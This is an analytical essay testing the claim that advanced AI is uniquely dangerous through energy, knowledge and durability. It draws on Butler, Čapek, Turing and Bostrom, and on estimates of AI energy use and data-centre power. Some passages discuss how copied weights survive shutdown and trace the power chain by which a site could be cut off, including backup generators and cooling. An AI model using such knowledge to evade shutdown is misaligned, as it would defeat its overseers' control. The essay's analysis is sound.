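# Would advanced AI be uniquely dangerous because of machines' energy, knowledge and durability?

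## The claim, where it comes from and what it assumes

Many people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a truly intelligent machine would be uniquely dangerous because it would have almost unlimited energy, vast knowledge, and a body stronger and longer-lasting than a human one. The argument is older than the electronic computer. It still appears in films and everyday conversation, and parts of it remain in technical writing about AI risk, although the list of advantages there has changed a good deal.

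### The argument in premises

Set out step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. An intelligent machine would have far more energy than a person.
2. It would have far more knowledge than a person.
3. Its body would be stronger than a person's and would last longer.
4. Advantages of this kind give whoever has them power over those who lack them.
5. A machine with power over people would be likely to use it against their interests.
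6. Nothing else combines these advantages.
7. Therefore intelligent machines are uniquely dangerous.

Power here means the ability to make people do things or to prevent them from acting. It has nothing to do with watts.

In conversation, people usually state premises 1 to 3 and jump to the conclusion. Those three are comparisons that anyone with the right figures can check. Premise 4 is a causal claim, and it isn't obvious, since elephants are stronger than people but have no power over them. Premise 5 is about what the machine would try to do, or what somebody would tell it to do, which can't be inferred from how much energy or knowledge it has. Premise 6 requires a comparison with every other dangerous thing in the world. The older texts are useful partly because they point out some of these gaps.

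### Butler, Čapek and Turing

Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) includes an account of machines as tireless, accurate and strong, written about seventy years before the first electronic computers. It appears in three chapters called "The Book of the Machines", presented as a treatise by an unnamed writer in an imaginary country, whose people read it and destroyed their machinery. The writer compares the machine with the worker beside it and says that the machine is alert when the man is weary, "needs no slumber", never loses patience, and has might "stronger than combined hundreds". The writer also says that calculating engines never drop a figure.

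Butler's writer fears the speed at which machines are turning into something else, not their strength. He says that none of the existing machines frighten him, but that no class of beings has ever advanced so quickly. He concedes that an animal copes better with emergencies than a machine, which "shows badly in a dilemma".

Butler also recognises that machines depend on people for energy, and lists the stokers, colliers, coal merchants, train crews and ships that supply steam engines with coal. Machines need people in order to reproduce, too, much as red clover needs the bumblebee. The writer still concludes that machines are in charge, because people depend on them in turn. He argues that steam has allowed the human population to grow so much that suddenly losing it would bring anarchy, and that if people lost every machine and all mechanical knowledge at once, they would be extinct in six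 weeks. The machines "serve that they may rule". On this account power comes from being necessary, so a weak, short-lived machine that needs a lot of fuel could have as much power as a strong one.

Butler's novel also includes a reply from a second writer, who holds that machines are detachable limbs. A spade lengthens the forearm, a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once, and a man keeps his memory in his pocketbook. This writer ranks people by horsepower, with millionaires at the top. If he is right, premises 1 to 3 should compare an intelligent machine with people and all their other machines, rather than with people alone. A person with a power station, a library and an excavator has plenty of energy, knowledge and strength. But the reply holds only as long as the machine does what its owner wants, and the treatise's writer had already declined to put much trust in "the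 moral sense of any machine".

Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R.* (1920) gives these advantages to robots in human form. The initials stand for Rossum's Universal Robots, and John Jordan, in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’*, traces the new word "robot" to *robota*, the forced labour of serfs. A factory makes the robots from an artificial living substance mixed in vats, not from metal.

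The robots' memory is as good as the popular claim requires. In Čapek's original the factory's director, Domin, says a robot could repeat a twenty-volume encyclopaedia in order after one reading, but never thinks of anything new. The evidence for their strength is thinner. In the English stage version of 1923, by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair, Domin shows a visitor two manual labourers "as powerful as a small tractor". The matching scene in Czech has neither the labourers nor the tractor. In both versions an engineer boasts that one robot replaces two and a half workmen, far fewer than Butler's hundreds. The robots in both are also less durable than people. The better ones last about twenty years, and an earlier line of giants kept losing its limbs.

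The robots have these abilities for years and do nothing with them. In *R.U.R. and the test of time*, Susan Stepney finds two possible causes of the revolt that follows. Dr Gall, the head of research, has altered a few hundred robots to make them more like people, and governments have been buying robots as soldiers. Stepney thinks the altered robots learned to hate and gave the order to revolt, and that hundreds of millions of unaltered ones obeyed. The librarian robot Radius, one of the altered few, tells his protector that he wants "to be master over people". So Čapek had to add a motive, weapons and great numbers before the robots' memory and strength became a threat. Even then the robots lose, because the only written instructions for making them are gone, and without replacements they will all wear out within twenty years.

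The computing pioneer Alan Turing cited Butler's novel. In a 1951 radio talk, he said that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient by cutting off their electricity at strategic moments, we should "feel greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks 2019). In another talk from about the same time, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", he argued that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so we should expect them to take control at some stage, in the way Butler described.

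Scholars still disagree about how serious Turing was, and he spent only a few sentences on the step from outthinking people to controlling them. He gave his machines no notable physical strength or special supply of fuel, but they last indefinitely and improve by talking to one another.

### What the machine is today

Most of today's AI has no body of its own either. Its main part is a model, a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units somewhat shorter than a word on average. The model stores what it has learned in its weights, a long list of numbers that training adjusts little by little to improve the outputs. The weights are a computer file, and anyone who has the file can copy it exactly, which nobody can do with a brain.

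The weights do no work until someone loads them onto chips and runs them. Each running instance is a copy, and an operator with enough chips can run thousands of copies from the same weights at once, each on a different task. The usual chip is the GPU, or graphics processing unit, which engineers first developed to draw images on screens and which also suits the arithmetic inside models. Companies install GPUs in data centres, which are buildings or campuses of computers with their own electricity supply and cooling.

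An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. If a program crashes, a plain chatbot will suggest a reason when asked, while an agent can open the program, change a line, run it, read the new error and try again.

These parts matter for the old argument because its premises concern different ones. The data centre uses the energy, and the weights hold the knowledge. Bodily strength belongs to a robot, if there is one, and a model can switch from one robot to another. A machine that has all three advantages in one body, as Radius does, is a special case.

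### Bostrom's ten advantages

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the comparison most systematically in *Superintelligence* (2014). Wilks argues that science fiction helped to motivate the book, but Bostrom's list of advantages looks little like Čapek's. The first five items concern hardware and the other five software. AI Impacts reprints the passage in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

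| Advantage of digital minds | Bostrom's reason | Part of the old claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of computing elements | Neurons peak at about 200 cycles a second, microprocessors at about 2 billion | None |
| Internal communication speed | Nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second at most, optical signals at the speed of light | None |
| Number of computing elements | Skull size and metabolism limit the brain to somewhat under 100 billion neurons; a computer can fill a warehouse | None directly |
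| Storage capacity | People hold four or five items in working memory, and their long-term memory is limited too | Knowledge |
| Reliability, lifespan, sensors | Brains tire after a few hours and decay after a few decades | Tirelessness, durability |
| Editability | Experiments are easier on software than on living brains | None |
| Duplicability | Software copies quickly and exactly; a newborn child remembers nothing of what its parents learned | Durability, in part |
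| Goal coordination | Identical programs could share one aim, which large human groups hardly ever do | None |
| Memory sharing | Programs could swap data files in place of long training | Knowledge |
| New modules and algorithms | A digital mind could have special machinery for engineering or strategy, as people have for vision | None |

Bostrom's list includes storage and lifespan but not energy supply or bodily strength. He comes closest to discussing energy when he remarks that metabolism limits the size of a brain, but that point is about how large a mind can grow, not how much energy is available to it. Part of the reason for the omissions is that he was listing advantages in intelligence. Leaving out strength therefore does not prove that it is irrelevant to danger, but it does show that the best-known modern case for worry can be made without it.

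The simple reason for leaving them out is that people have long lived with stronger machines. AISafety.info, an introductory website, mentions that bulldozers are stronger than we are and bridges are sturdier, then moves straight on to general problem-solving, where it suggests machines could outdo us as well. Kaj Sotala's survey of machine advantages likewise lists processing power first among the hardware advantages.

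Duplication, shared goals and shared memory, which Bostrom lists among the advantages of software, belong to a population of machines, whereas the popular claim compares one machine with one person. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of one program, with what they have learned synchronised every hour. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, bases much of his own warning on this pooling of knowledge. Bostrom adds some qualifications that readers tend to leave out. Minds can swap memories only if they store them in a standard format, and in 2014 he still thought that the brain's computing capacity compared favourably with that of digital computers.

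*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, combines the old list with the new one. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the laws of physics permit minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep or eat, copy themselves and trade experiences. They base the speed claim on the fact that a transistor can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times, a ratio of at least ten million. If it took a thousand transistor operations in sequence to do the work of one neural spike, the transistor would still be 10,000 times faster. They offer this as an illustration of what is physically possible, not a measurement of any existing model.

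Yudkowsky and Soares add that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage. This makes the argument easier to defend, because it no longer requires superiority in energy, knowledge and durability together. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors, who turned relatively small advantages into dominance. The example gives some support to premise 4 but none to premise 6, because the conquistadors were people.

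### Energy, durability and uniqueness

"Unlimited energy" can mean that a machine never tires, or that it never runs out of fuel. Butler's engine never tires but stops without coal. The robots in *R.U.R.* work until somebody blows the noon whistle, but they need food, which the company's business manager counts in the three-quarters of a cent that each robot costs per hour. The minds that Yudkowsky and Soares describe do not eat, but the computers they run on need electricity. Tirelessness is a real advantage over any single person, but a smaller one over an organisation, since hospitals and steelworks have long run around the clock in shifts. An endless supply of fuel would be far more alarming, because nobody could then stop the machine by cutting off its power, as Turing had in mind. People who make the popular argument tend to treat evidence that machines do not tire as evidence that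 their power cannot be cut off.

"Durable" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that a machine's body is hard to break and slow to wear out, or that its software survives the hardware it runs on. A tough body matters in a physical struggle, while surviving software matters when people try to shut a system down, because smashing a computer doesn't affect a copy of the weights in another country. Turing's remark that the machines would not die makes most sense as a remark about software. Čapek's robots lack this second kind of durability, and they perish because their bodies fail and no copy of the recipe remains. Even weights that survive on a disk can't do anything until they have working chips and electricity again.

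People who make this claim differ most in what they mean by "uniquely". Some may mean only that an intelligent machine is more dangerous than a clever person. This version is the easiest to defend but not very informative, since an army or a large company is also more dangerous than a clever person. Others may mean that AI differs in kind from other technologies, including nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. They then have to name a feature that those technologies lack, usually an agent's ability to choose its own next step and revise its plan when people resist. That argument depends little on energy, knowledge or durability.

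These traits do not seem to be enough by themselves to make AI uniquely dangerous, which is the bolder claim the popular argument makes if taken literally. A hydroelectric dam has more energy than any person, a national library holds more knowledge, and a stone bridge lasts longer, but nobody expects any of them to take over. A believer can fairly reply that the argument was always about an intelligent machine that has all these traits and acts on its own account. But then the danger comes mostly from the machine's intelligence and aims, and the other traits increase it. An agent already working against people is harder to deal with if it never has to rest, can draw on most of what people have written, and survives the loss of any computer it runs on.

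## How much energy machine thinking needs

Machines and people are best compared by how much thinking each gets from the energy it uses. The first premise of the popular argument is that an intelligent machine would have far more energy than a person, but it may also need more. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) gives the rate of energy use as about 20 watts for a human brain and about 100 watts for a whole human body. A single H100, a GPU common in data centres, needs hundreds of watts, and a large model may run on many GPUs.

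### Hinton's trade-off

Part of this difference comes from the way digital machines are made easy to copy. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton explains that engineers designed digital computers so that a person could tell them exactly what to do, which requires every machine to run the same program with the same result. No two transistors are perfectly alike, so manufacturers make them very precisely, and designers make each one switch fully "on" or "off" so that small differences don't affect the answer. This takes a lot of energy, but it also means that a file of weights that works on one chip works on another. Hinton calls such a model immortal because what it has learned survives the destruction of any particular chip.

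A digital chip multiplies two numbers by switching many transistors. An analog circuit can instead multiply them by applying a voltage to a resistor, because the current that flows equals the voltage times the conductance. It can add the results by joining wires, because their currents add up where they meet. These operations need very little energy. The conductance also serves as the stored weight, so the circuit doesn't have to fetch the weight from a separate memory. *Mortal Computation* (2023) makes a thermodynamic case for building machines this way, with memory and calculation in the same material.

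The drawback is that manufacturing leaves small differences between devices, and as *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) points out, these unavoidably affect any computation that relies on the hardware's own physics. A learning procedure can adapt to one device's quirks, but the resulting weights suit only that device. The connection strengths in one person's brain would likewise be useless in another's, so what people know dies with them unless they teach it. An old analog computer would also have to train a new one to imitate its outputs, and Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process". Thousands of digital copies can pool what they have learned without this training.

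If Hinton is right, heavy energy use is a disadvantage of digital intelligence rather than a strength, but it makes exact copying possible. He still thinks the trade-off favours machines wherever energy is plentiful, according to *Frontiers of AI*, an attendee's notes on a talk he gave in Toronto in 2025.

The trade-off may be less strict than he suggests. Engineers might learn to read the settings out of an analog chip and correct for its quirks when they write them into another one. Some of the energy saving also comes from keeping memory next to the calculation, which precise digital chips could do too. A future machine might therefore use little energy and still be easy to copy, but the large models now in use run on digital chips without these savings.

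### Energy per operation

One way to compare the energy efficiency of brains and chips is to count each signal that crosses a synapse (a junction between neurons) as one multiplication on a chip. Olin-Ammentorp assumes that the brain has 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, that each carries a signal 0.7 times a second on average, and that the brain runs on 20 watts. This gives 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule (the energy used in one second at a power of one watt). Most of the 170 AI chips in the survey he used fall short of even the lower figure. Some chips that work with very short, imprecise numbers reach or exceed that figure, and he thinks the gap could disappear within a decade.

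Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, estimates a much larger efficiency advantage for the brain. He puts the brain at 50 trillion to 5,000 trillion operations per joule. For AI hardware in 2026 he uses 1 trillion, well below the manufacturers' peak figures, because real systems also use energy to move data and keep cool, and are idle part of the time. By these figures, the brain is 50 to 5,000 times as efficient.

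Most of the disagreement is about how many operations a brain performs per second. The count is fairly low if an operation is a signal crossing a synapse, but orders of magnitude higher if operations also include the processing in a neuron's branches and the slower chemical changes around it. Olin-Ammentorp's lowest figure and Sharma's highest differ more than a thousandfold, which is too much to firmly rank brains against machines.

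Physics also sets a minimum energy for computation, called the Landauer limit. Erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the absolute temperature. Erasure turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one. This reduces disorder, so by the second law of thermodynamics disorder must increase somewhere else, usually as heat in the surroundings. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, the limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule could erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

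If each operation erased only one bit, this limit would allow 350 million times Sharma's trillion operations per joule. One multiplication involves many bits, but even if each operation erased 1,000, the limit would allow about 350,000 times as many operations per joule as AI hardware now achieves. A machine that erases information as it works must use some energy, but physics allows machine thinking to use far less than it does now. Brains are also far from the limit.

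### Energy per word

Words are easier to compare than operations, since people and language models both produce them. People in conversation speak about 200 words a minute. A 20-watt brain uses 1,200 joules in that minute, or 6 joules per word. Slow speakers, at 100 words a minute, use 12 joules per word, and fast ones, at 300, use 4. Olin-Ammentorp counts all the energy the brain uses, although the brain also handles sight and keeps the body running, because nobody can switch those functions off to talk. He then took public measurements of 12 language models on recent GPUs, assumed two tokens per word, and found that the models used clearly less energy per word than people.

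This result holds only when the GPU serves many requests together. To produce a token, the GPU has to fetch the model's weights from memory, which costs a good deal of energy, but it can apply the same fetched weights to a whole batch of requests. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token roughly as

*E*(*b*) = (*mb* + *k*) / *b* = *m* + *k*/*b*

where *b* is the number of requests in the batch, *k* is the fixed cost of fetching the weights, and *m* is the extra cost that each request adds. A request that runs alone bears the whole of *k*, while one in a batch of 100 bears a hundredth of it. Beyond a certain size, bigger batches save little more and keep every user waiting longer. A brain manages its 6 joules with a single conversation.

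Whether a model uses more energy per word than a human speaker can depend on its set-up. *Position* (2026), a paper on treating AI as a process that turns energy into tokens, lists measurements for models with about 65 billion weights. A standard model in batches of eight used about 3.5 joules per token. Storing its weights in 4 bits each instead of 16 cut this to 1.2, and a design with a compressed working memory, in batches of 24, reached 1.1. At two tokens per word, the standard model uses about 7 joules per word, slightly more than a speaker, and the other two use less than half as much as a speaker. These figures are rough, because the measurements come from different laboratories and conditions and English text usually has fewer than two tokens per word. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a wider range of 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per output token, or about 0.4 to 7 joules.

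The machine's energy advantage over the brain shrinks on longer tasks. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, estimate that a typical query to a large, well-run model uses 0.31 watt-hours, about what a brain uses in 56 seconds. They estimate that long reasoning and agentic queries use more than ten times as much, partly because the model produces more tokens and partly because the servers can handle fewer such queries at once.

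Each new token also takes more energy as a text grows, because the model has to read stored results for all the earlier text every time it writes one. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, fitted a formula for this to measurements of 13 models. They calculate that an agentic request takes 13 times as much energy as an ordinary one, or 4.8 times if the server reuses its earlier work on the same text. Token counts are therefore a poor guide to energy use. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) compared three systems of coding agents and found that the one with the fewest tokens used the most energy.

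### Energy to learn

Brains compare best with machines on learning. Olin-Ammentorp uses the whole body's 100 watts here, because the whole body may help gather experience. Over 25 years that is about 22 million watt-hours, which he equates with training a model of 10 billion weights from scratch. Training larger models takes billions of watt-hours, and one billion would sustain about 45 people from birth to age 25. People can also learn something new within seconds and use it at once, while a model's weights change only with further training.

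But a model has to be trained only once, however many copies are run, while every human child has to learn from the beginning. If an operator runs 1,000 copies of a model that took a billion watt-hours to train, each copy's share is a million watt-hours, less than a twentieth of the figure for one person. This calculation slightly understates the energy the machine needs, because it leaves out failed training runs and the energy that went into raising the people who wrote the training text.

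Brains and machines rank differently on these measures mainly because a data centre, unlike a brain, can spread the energy needed to fetch weights over a batch of requests, and the energy used in training over all copies of the model. If a single copy served one person and all the training energy were counted against it, it would compare badly with a human being.

### The energy in a day's work

Energy per workday is a more useful measure than energy per word for judging what machines could do in the world. A workday-equivalent here means the amount of AI work that would take a skilled person eight hours. Its energy use is the number of tokens it requires multiplied by the energy per token.

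The best-documented energy figure comes from *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, 2026), in which the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather examined eight weeks of his own work with the coding agent Claude Code. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. The model wrote only about 0.4% of these. About 96% were earlier text that it reread, because an agent rereads the whole session history at every step.

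Hausfather could count the tokens exactly, but he had to estimate the energy because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's energy use per token. His central estimate is 170 kilowatt-hours, with a range of 70 to 330. The central estimate is equivalent to 53 watt-hours per million tokens.

The number of tokens in a day's work is less certain. On analysts' tasks, such as building financial models and turning spreadsheets into dashboards, AI has used very roughly 7 to 30 million tokens to do what takes a person eight hours. A reasonable central figure is 12 million, although harder work might need 100 million. At 53 watt-hours per million tokens, 12 million tokens take about 0.64 kilowatt-hours. In eight hours, a human brain uses 0.16 kilowatt-hours and the whole body uses 0.8, so the machine needs four times as much energy as the brain and slightly less than the body. The body also needs energy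 outside working hours, which brings its total to about 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day.

Working backwards from the price of tokens gives an energy estimate about thirty times the one from Hausfather's figures. Suppose that 12 million tokens sell for $1.40 per million, or $16.80 in all. If 60% of that revenue pays for running the service, the cost is about $10. If 12% of that cost is electricity, it comes to $1.21, which buys about 20 kilowatt-hours at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour.

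The assumed cost of running the service accounts for part of this gap. *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that serving Anthropic's Opus models costs $0.16 to $0.29 per million tokens, against an average price of $1.20 to $1.90. The estimate depends on guesses about the models' sizes. If it is right, most of the price is margin, and the 20 kilowatt-hours fall to between 4 and 7.

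Prices can also change for reasons that have little to do with electricity. When Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it cut the price of fresh input by 20% and the price of re-reading stored text by 60%, according to CloudZero, a company that sells tools for tracking cloud spending. The new model may be cheaper to run, but we can't tell from the prices by how much. Hausfather's estimate is open to the same doubt, because he assumed from the prices of the time that re-reading a token takes 10% of the energy of reading it fresh.

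The energy that models use to re-read text could account for much of the remaining gap. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed 0.99 billion tokens from one engineer's ten weeks with Claude Code, 95% of them re-read. EcoLogits, an estimator that counts the text a model writes but not the text it reads, gave about 10 kilowatt-hours. Adding the energy used to consult the stored text each time the model writes a token raised the estimate to about 250 kilowatt-hours. Nobody has checked either method against an electricity meter for sessions this long, and Vartziotis and colleagues think their figure is towards the high end of what is plausible.

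| Method | Watt-hours per million tokens | Kilowatt-hours per workday-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| EcoLogits, output only | 10 | 0.12 |
| Hausfather, central estimate | 53 | 0.64 |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, with re-reading | 250 | 3 |
| Price, with the lower serving cost | 320–580 | 4–7 |
| Price, with 60% of revenue as cost | 1,680 | 20 |

Prices also have to cover electricity that these per-token estimates leave out, such as what GPUs use while waiting for requests. The true figure is probably between a few tenths of a kilowatt-hour and several kilowatt-hours, which would mean that a machine uses about as much energy to think as a person does, or several times more.

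A site that draws 1,037 megawatts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor, uses 24.9 million kilowatt-hours a day. That is enough for about 39 million workday-equivalents at 0.64 kilowatt-hours each, or about 1.2 million at 20 kilowatt-hours each.

Neither number is a forecast, because the division assumes that the site does only this work, with no training and no idle machines, that it has enough chips of the right kind, and that someone has 39 million days of suitable work to assign. It also assumes that the agents produce acceptable work without many failed attempts or much human checking, and that 12 million tokens is a fair average beyond the tasks AI already does well.

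Workday-equivalents also don't translate into a number of artificial workers. Shiller (2026) points out in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* that one model on one cluster of GPUs might provide the conversation for a hundred different virtual friends, which makes it hard to say how many individuals there are.

Even the lower number is as large as the workforce of a big city. Machines' energy advantage is in how much energy one owner can turn into thought. A data centre owner who doubles the electricity supply and the number of chips can get roughly twice the work, whereas a person who eats twice as much does not think twice as much. The energy supply is large but limited.

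### Working without rest

"Unlimited energy" can also mean that a machine never tires. A serious test of this came in August 2026, when Anthropic set dozens of AI agents to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check line by line. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, but mathematicians expected that turning it into a form the proof checker Lean accepts would take years. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the agents did it in 11 days and produced 13 million lines of code.

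A timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* shows AI agents working through the nights, with one checking a map between two curves at 3:13 a.m. on the second day and another planning part of the argument at 2:31 a.m. on the seventh. Their pace did not drop. They had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day, more than 10,000 by the sixth and about 30,300 by the end. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major step, and they finished it that evening. People occasionally suggested priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

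Agents can also work on a smaller problem for days using ordinary consumer subscriptions. Anthropic describes an experiment in which its researchers ran agents on three personal Claude plans. The agents took three days to write a computer-checked proof of Vinogradov's three primes theorem, the theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

Agents have problems that resemble fatigue. In several of Anthropic's earlier attempts on Fermat's theorem, the agents started well but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used a platform called Prove2Me, which kept a map of all the statements, showed which ones still needed a proof, and described each in ordinary language so that other agents could find it. The agents could keep working for 11 days because much of the project's memory was stored outside them.

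An agent also uses more energy per step as a session gets longer. In the engineer's records that Vartziotis and colleagues studied, the model re-read about 70,000 tokens per step in the first tenth of a session and 372,000 in the last tenth, while the amount it wrote stayed about the same. They estimate that starting a fresh session for every task would have cut energy use by up to 61%, although the agent would have lost information it might have needed. People keep most of their memories when they sleep to recover, whereas an agent that starts afresh keeps only what a person or program wrote down from earlier sessions.

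This kind of mathematics also suits tireless workers unusually well. Lean rejects any proof with a gap, so agents working overnight could not build new theorems on a faulty proof. They could still waste effort trying to prove a false statement, so other agents usually checked each statement first. Most work outside mathematics has no automatic checker, so an agent that misunderstands a business plan on Monday could build on the mistake all week.

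The Fermat run took a lot of energy. It used about six billion output tokens. *Photons = Tokens* gives a middle value of 0.0005 watt-hours per output token, which puts the total at 3,000 kilowatt-hours. If the agents re-read their own text as heavily as Hausfather's did, his figures would imply about 80,000 kilowatt-hours. Both are rough guesses, because Anthropic has not published the model's real consumption. The lower figure is about what three people's bodies use in a year, and the higher is about what ninety people's use. The agents needed that energy within 11 days, without a break in the supply.

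## Where AI's electricity comes from and who can cut it off

The agents that proved Fermat's theorem ran without breaks, but they would have stopped if their data centres had lost electricity. Whether machines have unlimited energy depends on how much electricity AI needs, where it comes from and who controls it.

### The largest sites

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates the power capacity of AI data centres around the world. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego uses on average. The table shows the three largest sites in November and the five largest that companies plan to complete by 2028. A dash marks a figure outside those rankings. Epoch AI also lists each site's owners and users.

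| Site | Owner | Users | Megawatts, November 2026 | Megawatts planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 1,925 (2028) |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 946 | 1,531 (2027) |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | – |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | – | 2,263 (2028) |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | OpenAI | – | 1,750 (2028) |
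| Hyperion | Meta | Meta | – | 1,632 (2028) |

At five of these six sites, the owner provides computing to another company. Anthropic and OpenAI, which make some of the most capable models, therefore rely on other firms to run many of the computers they use.

The figures are estimates. Where Epoch AI knows the number and type of chips, it multiplies the number by the electricity each chip's server draws. Elsewhere it may have to work from the size of the cooling equipment in satellite images, which is less reliable. About 80% of the time, an estimate falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle that means a range of roughly 740 to 1,450 megawatts, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The ranking also measures capacity, which a site doesn't always use in full, but it leaves out the electricity for cooling. Epoch AI usually allows another 20% at peak for a company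 like Amazon, which would bring New Carlisle to about 1,240 megawatts.

The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The planned sites imply slower growth, because the largest would be only a little over twice the size of New Carlisle in about a year and a half. But the ranking leaves out planned sites where construction hasn't begun, so a larger one could still appear.

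### AI's share of the world's electricity

The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA). That was about 1.7% of the 28,600 terawatt-hours the world used that year, by the figures in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. AI accounts for only part of the data centres' use, because they also store files, stream video and run websites.

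In November 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity by 2030 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). That would be about 3% of the 33,600 terawatt-hours the agency expects the world to use (Down To Earth, *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*).

With shares this small, AI is unlikely to run short of electricity worldwide soon. The difficulty is getting a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) to one place. The size of a country's electricity supply matters too. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of what the United States generates, but about 90% of what the United Kingdom generates.

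The slowest part of building a data centre is often outside the site. Developers can build one on empty land in under two years, but the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists six bottlenecks measured in years: gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory chips and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one tightly connected unit. The IEA expects the shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need to last until at least the end of 2027. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, which lengthened the wait for other buyers. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that projects with a combined capacity of more than 2,500 gigawatts are waiting for grid connections worldwide. These projects include wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centres, so data centres may not make up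 most of the queue.

These shortages may delay AI's growth more than they limit it. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) argues that the United States will probably find enough electricity, because energy costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can also afford the energy. But the IEA has kept its 2030 projection close to the one it made in 2025, despite a surge in investment, because the bottlenecks make faster growth less likely.

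### From fuel to chip

Most of the electricity is generated from fuel. Kitson reports that by 2030 natural gas will supply about 60% of the electricity for data centres in the United States and coal nearly half of that for AI data centres in China, while renewable sources will meet about 70% of the demand in the European Union. People have to keep extracting and delivering the gas and coal. In 2026, war in the Middle East disrupted shipments of liquefied gas through the Strait of Hormuz, and gas prices in Asia and Europe rose to their highest levels since the energy crisis of 2022–23.

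Ownership varies from country to country, but a typical chain looks like this:

| Step | Usual owner | Who staffs it | What happens if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Gas and coal producers, pipeline companies | Drillers, miners, pipeline controllers | Gas plants soon stop; coal plants can burn their stockpiles |
| Generation | Utilities and other generating companies, sometimes the data centre's owner | Plant operators and mechanics | Other plants on the grid usually cover the loss |
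| Transmission | Utilities or grid companies, some of them state-owned | Control-room staff and line crews | The site loses its grid supply unless a second line reaches it |
| Substation | The utility or the data centre's owner | Electrical technicians | Some or all of the site switches to backup |
| Backup | The data centre's owner | Site technicians and fuel drivers | Nothing, unless the main supply has failed as well |
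| Cooling | The data centre's owner, often with a local water company | Site technicians | Chips overheat within minutes, then slow down or shut off |

Electricity travels at a much higher voltage than computers can use because this reduces the energy lost in the line. The loss is proportional to the square of the current, so at ten times the voltage the same power needs a tenth of the current and loses a hundredth as much energy. Transformers at a substation must then lower the voltage for the computers. They are heavy, often made to order and hard to replace quickly, so damage to a few of them could keep a site off the grid for a long time.

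If the grid supply fails, a data centre automatically switches to batteries, which power it for the few minutes that its diesel generators need to start. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia caused data centres using about 1,500 megawatts to disconnect from the grid almost at once, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid. Cutting the power at the substation therefore doesn't stop a data centre immediately. Somebody also has to stop the generators or wait for their fuel to run out.

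The wait might not be long at a very large site. Epoch AI notes that one of the data centres Amazon is building for Anthropic has plans for 238 emergency diesel generators. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so a one-gigawatt site would need about 250,000 litres an hour, or around eight road tankers. American air-pollution rules also discourage long use, because running generators on this scale for just a few hours could trigger strict permit requirements.

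Cooling is just as necessary as electricity. A common type of server rack holds 72 GPUs and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Almost all of that energy becomes heat. Liquid flowing through metal plates on the chips carries the heat to water, and large chillers outside release it into the air. The pumps and chillers also need electricity, so a site's backup power has to run them too.

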